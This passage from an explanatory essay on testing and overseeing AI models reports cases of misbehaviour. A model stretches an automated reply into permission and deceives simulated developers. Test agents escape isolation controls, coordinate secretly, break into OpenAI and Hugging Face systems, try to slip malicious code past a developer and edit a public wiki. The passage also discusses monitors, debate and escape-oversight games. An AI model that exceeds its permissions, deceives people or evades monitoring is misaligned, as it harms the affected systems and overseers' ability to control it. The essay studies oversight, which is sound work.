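Taken alone, OpenAI's result suggests that Astra respects limits far better than Sol, while AISI's suggests that it respects them less than Sol does. Both results may be accurate for their own settings. OpenAI warns that its test covers just two planted services. It says that it didn't build training tasks to target the test, though it did penalise cheating in training generally. AISI warns that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated and sometimes noticed errors in the simulation. AISI's result is less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, but Mythos 5 had already shown that a model can hold that belief wrongly.

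The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The system card gives a lower rate from AISI's testing than AISI later published.

This benefits users who write clear instructions, but it makes the overall rate in use hard to predict. Suppose one user in ten leaves the limits vague, and Astra's rates in use match these. It would go out of bounds in $0.1\times 12\%+0.9\times 0.4\%=1.56\%$ of tasks, and about three quarters of the failures would come from users who left the limits vague. To forecast the overall rate, a developer has to know how people will phrase their requests as well as how the model responds to them.

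Astra's reasoning partly explains why it went too far. It often asked for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. In some runs it treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. Astra's behaviour looks more like stretching its permission to finish a task than pursuing a secret plan, though the simulated software developers it deceived would have had reason to object either way.

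### What the Hugging Face incident revealed

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards, under controls designed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. The attack took place on 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

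Researchers had long known that agents exploit flaws in their tests, so a developer could have foreseen some cheating. METR, which investigated independently, concluded in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers. Theft of the answers would have been the most obvious thing to predict, and a developer who had guarded only the answers would have missed this other motive.

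METR also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The rule of three assumes that runs fail independently, and these did not. If one agent's discovery can draw in hundreds of others, a clean result from 1,200 runs may provide little more evidence than a clean result from a few independent ones.

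Something similar happened in AISI's own tests the same month. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same problem. Later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind. Agents also tried to trick a real software developer into accepting malicious code, but the developer refused. According to Help Net Security, nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and the extent of the deception surprised AISI's researchers. In late October, almost three months after the incident, AISI (2026) published an analysis of how alignment failures had contributed to it.

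Developers could have measured one warning sign before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI later examined a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning on very similar problems. Sol had speculated about whether other agents were present and whether it could contact them in 43% of these attempts, compared with under 4% for Astra. A developer who had looked for such speculation before July might have been suspicious of the supposed isolation. It was easy to measure once developers knew from the incident that it mattered.

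AISI thinks past incidents are valuable for building tests, and it based its scope test of Astra on them. But it says that finding failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and unsolved problem. OpenAI had already encountered this problem when a long-running model failed during internal use in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed.

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, accepts that some failures will appear only after release and proposes finding them faster. In this OpenAI method, an AI model reads users' responses in real conversations to detect that something went wrong and work out what it was. Like Silver and Sutton's fitness user, these users have to react to a problem before anyone can correct it, so this method is also likely to miss harm they don't notice.

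Outsiders can compare tests with real behaviour only if they hear about the failures. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company also promised to publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. Without such reports, a model's public record may look clean because outsiders have not seen its failures.

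### When a bad result is enough

A test can be worth running even if it doesn't predict the exact failure rate in use. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results, and it didn't need to know whether the model would deceive people or exceed its permissions in 1% of real tasks or 5%.

Bad test results are generally easier to act on than good ones. A model that recognises a test has an obvious reason to behave well and usually little reason to behave badly, so misbehaviour is a fairly reliable warning. The exception is a model that misbehaves because it thinks the situation isn't real, but even that model might misbehave in use if it mistook a real situation for a test. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model may be safe or may only have recognised the test. OpenAI therefore had stronger grounds for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra than tests alone could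 have given it for declaring the model safe.

The cancellation also prevents anyone from checking the tests against public use. If developers release only the models that do well in tests, they can learn from public use that a test was too lenient, but never that it was too strict.

### Comparing forecasts with use

OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers, so it could compare forecasts of misbehaviour with what happens. Before each of several releases, OpenAI would use replayed work and near misses to predict how often each kind of serious misbehaviour will occur in the first few million real tasks. It would publish these predictions and list the kinds of failure it had tested for. After release, independent auditors would measure the real rates by checking a random sample of tasks and every serious incident, both by hand and with OpenAI's monitor.

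Tests would predict use if the real rates were usually within, say, a factor of three of the forecasts, and if nearly all the serious incidents were of kinds on the list. A good test result would not be enough reason to release a model if the real rates were repeatedly ten or a hundred times higher than forecast, or if the worst incidents were repeatedly of kinds nobody had thought to test for.

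## Whether people can judge work they could not have done

People who can't predict what a system will do may still be able to check what it produces, even if it is much better at the work than they are. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Most people would need a while to find two prime numbers whose product is 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 89 × 97 gives that product.

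### Work that a machine can check

Formal mathematics is the best case, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how AlphaProof learned by RL to write proofs in Lean. According to Google DeepMind (2024), AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score.

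People can rely on a Lean proof even if it is as strange as AlphaGo's move 37, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. But they have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a company wants a proof that its program never deletes a customer's files, but the formal statement covers only one folder. Lean will accept a correct proof of that statement, even though the program may still delete files elsewhere. Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof.

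Only some of OpenAI's recent mathematical results have this protection. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems and that most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that its model had formalised all ten results in an earlier set.

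OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others. These 17 are about 2% of the total, but they include only the problems somebody has found. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Finding those errors will be slow if specialists can't follow the text. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, according to Infobae.

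A paper published with a Lean proof may not give the same argument that the computer checked. In September OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, in which case mathematicians can trust the result but can't rely on the paper to explain it.

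Few other jobs have a checker this good. A programmer can run tests, but tests cover only some inputs, and models have learned to exploit the gaps. A clinical trial can show whether a drug works, but it takes years and puts patients at some risk. A company can see whether a strategy made money, but not always whether it did so honestly. Nobody has an automatic check for an argument that a new AI system is safe. Pachocki hopes to automate this kind of work, and Byrnes thinks people will judge it badly.

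### Debate

*Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people supervise systems whose work they could not judge unaided. One such method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge.

Suppose a model presents a 1,000-page proof that the judge can't follow. A second model, rewarded for winning the debate, says that line 12 on page 412 is false. The first has to defend that line, perhaps by breaking it into smaller steps, and the second attacks the weakest of those. Eventually they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check. Debate should work if it is harder to defend a falsehood than to expose one, but it should fail if the error is spread thinly over the whole argument or if both models agree to deceive the judge.

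The early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that a single round of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success with longer debates about stories the judges had not read. Compared with no debate, these raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and of AI judges from 48% to 76%. Later that year Zachary Kenton and colleagues confirmed that debate helps a judge who lacks information the debaters have. When the judge had the same information but was a weaker model, the results were mixed. This is closer to a person judging a more capable system, so Khan's figures are probably too encouraging.

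### Learning from a weaker teacher

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from labels that a weaker supervisor has provided, some of them wrong. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 with a small model standing in for the human supervisor. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{P_{\text{weak-to-strong}}-P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{strong}}-P_{\text{weak}}}$$

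$P_{\text{weak}}$ is the supervisor's accuracy, $P_{\text{strong}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and $P_{\text{weak-to-strong}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on the supervisor's labels. If these are 60%, 80% and 72%, the strong model recovered $12/20$, or 60%, of the gap. A score of 0 means the strong model only matched its supervisor.

Strong models usually did better than the weaker models that supervised them. GPT-4, supervised by a model about as capable as GPT-2, came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks when its training also favored its own confident answers. It improved on its supervisor much less when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

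A student can outperform its teacher in this way because it may already have learned the concept in pretraining and need the labels only to identify which concept to apply. Random mistakes in the labels have no pattern to learn, but a strong student can learn consistent ones, such as always marking long answers too generously. People make many mistakes of this kind. A system with no pretraining on human writing would also be less likely to have learned the concept already.

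Calculating $P_{\text{strong}}$ requires correct labels, so developers can measure the gap recovered only on work that someone can already judge. They have to assume that the method works equally well on the rest.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how quickly oversight gets worse as the system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role, then fitted lines relating those ratings to the model's general ability, as measured on a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

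They used these lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher in general ability. At that gap, people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers have to identify a secret enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge has to pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
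| Backdoor Code | A reviewer has to spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor has to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other three games, so Debate's much higher estimate is not directly comparable with theirs. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens, with Debate levelling off at about 50%.

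All four figures assume that the developer uses the best number of steps. Several steps make a chain like the one a reader suggested to Byrnes, in which each trusted model oversees the next, slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed. Suppose general ability helps both roles equally, and the overseer has an advantage of $A$ points against an equally able opponent because its task is easier. Splitting a gap of $D$ points into $n$ equal steps then gives an overall chance of success of

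$$\left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(D/n-A)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

This is a special case of Engels and colleagues' formula. With a gap of 400 points and invented advantages, it gives:

| Overseer's advantage | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 200 points | 24% | 25% | 17% |
| 600 points | 76% | 83% | 80% |

Intermediate overseers help a little when checking the work is much easier than evading the checks. Otherwise, they mostly add chances for oversight to fail. A developer therefore gains more by making the work easier to check than by adding overseers.

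The study's percentages deserve less weight than this pattern. The models were only role-playing on instruction, and in Wargames another model decided whether the escape had worked. The planted flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people. Engels and colleagues also found that better attackers wrote flaws that worked more often but were no better hidden. The debate results were also encouraging, because more capable judges did better while more capable debaters did not become harder to judge.

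### What persuades a human judge

In these games, AI models did the judging. Human judges have weaknesses of their own, and AI is now very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, AI systems and human experts tried to change people's views on British policy questions. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

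The AI seemed to win by saying more, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

These people were members of the public discussing politics and charity, so the study doesn't measure how well a specialist reviews an AI's work. But a reviewer who asks an AI to justify its own work is in a similar position, and may be impressed by the number of reasons. Limiting the length of the justification would be an easy precaution, as would having a second AI argue the other side, as in debate. The persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, but this doesn't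 help much if the reviewer's approval takes effect the same day.

### When people still add something

People can improve on an AI's judgement without being better judges overall, as long as they are sometimes right when it is wrong and someone can identify those cases. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured both conditions on 3,957 questions of the kind overseers face, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is lying. The human answer was the most common choice among three online raters.

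The raters were right on 62.5% of questions and a Claude Sonnet model on 65.3%. On 12.7% of questions, the raters were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. That 12.7-point gain over the model probably overstates how much people would add in general, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which models often fail. However, the raters were not specialists, who might have added more.

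The researchers found no reliable way to get that benefit. They tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and human–AI pairs, with several rules for choosing between the two answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

In one form of AI help, the raters saw the model's three best answers, in random order and with a reason for each. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions the model had got wrong but rose on questions it had got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed that its reviewers were now correcting far fewer of the AI's mistakes.

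Raters weren't randomly assigned to conditions, so other differences between them may explain part of the fall. But a second kind of help had much the same effect, which makes it more likely that the help caused the fall. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's, or showing them evidence without a verdict.

### Approving work and overseeing it

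Raters in an experiment answer one question at a time, but an agent can take thousands of actions a day. Reading the 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged around the Hugging Face attack would take more than six months of full-time work at one a minute. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people asked to approve a steady stream of actions soon develop approval fatigue, meaning they stop paying attention. People who let an agent do their work may also lose the skill they need to check it. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it learns to produce work that an inattentive person will accept.

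*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from users' own reports. Its argument about attention is still fairly convincing, because the problem is much older than AI agents. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people out of practice for the rare emergencies when they have to take over.

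Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out what real oversight needs. For example, an engineer who approves a coding agent's changes must receive the relevant information in time, notice the warning sign in it and understand what it means. She also needs the skill and authority to stop the change, and stopping it must still be possible and do some good.

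If any of these is missing, her approval is a formality. In July OpenAI had the power to shut down its agents, but for days it did not know that they had attacked anyone. An engineer at another company might see a problem immediately but have no authority to delay a release. Giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm gives the company somebody to blame, and Gaube and colleagues warn that it also creates an illusion of control.

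A company can test whether its reviewers are really checking an agent's work by planting errors in it, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Suppose it plants 40 errors and the reviewers catch 12, or 30%. If they also find 6 genuine errors, there were probably about 20 in total, so they missed about 14. This estimate assumes that genuine errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. If the agent is more capable than the people who planted the errors, its own errors may be harder to spot, in which case the reviewers will have missed more than 14.

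### Can AI oversee AI?

Other AI systems can review the work, since they don't get tired and can examine every action. Companies already do this, and it is hard to see how anyone could supervise thousands of agents otherwise. An AI overseer doesn't have to be as capable as the system it watches if its job is easier.

But people then have to trust the overseer, which might share the other system's blind spots or goals. Shi and colleagues found that the mistakes of two leading models had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a model and a group of people. Suppose two overseers each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same action 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.41 that rises to 4.7%, and with 0.60 to 6.4%. A second AI therefore helps much less than it would if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. A person helps somewhat more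 than a second AI, at least while people can still follow the work.

Using a less capable model as the overseer makes a secret plan less likely but widens the gap in ability. If the overseer is equally capable, that gap closes, but people again have to ask whether they can trust it. AI overseers reduce how much people have to judge, but somebody still has to judge the overseers. People can manage this if they can test the overseers on cases with known answers that resemble the real work, which gets harder as the work moves beyond what people can mark.

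### What would settle it

OpenAI's unformalised manuscripts are a good place to start. Before anyone translates them into Lean, independent testers could ask mathematicians to predict which proofs will fail. Some mathematicians would work alone, some with an AI assistant, and some would judge a debate between two models, all with the same amount of time. AI overseers would make their own predictions. Testers could then use Lean to check the predictions, but only for proofs that somebody managed to formalise or refute.

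The testers would have to repeat this with several generations of models and in fields without a formal checker, where they could, for example, check people's judgments against the results of long experiments that they had kept secret. People would be able to judge work they could not have done if, with whatever help worked best, they kept finding about the same share of serious errors as the models improved. If that share fell steadily, or if people found only the errors that AI overseers had already found without them, human approval would no longer add any safety.
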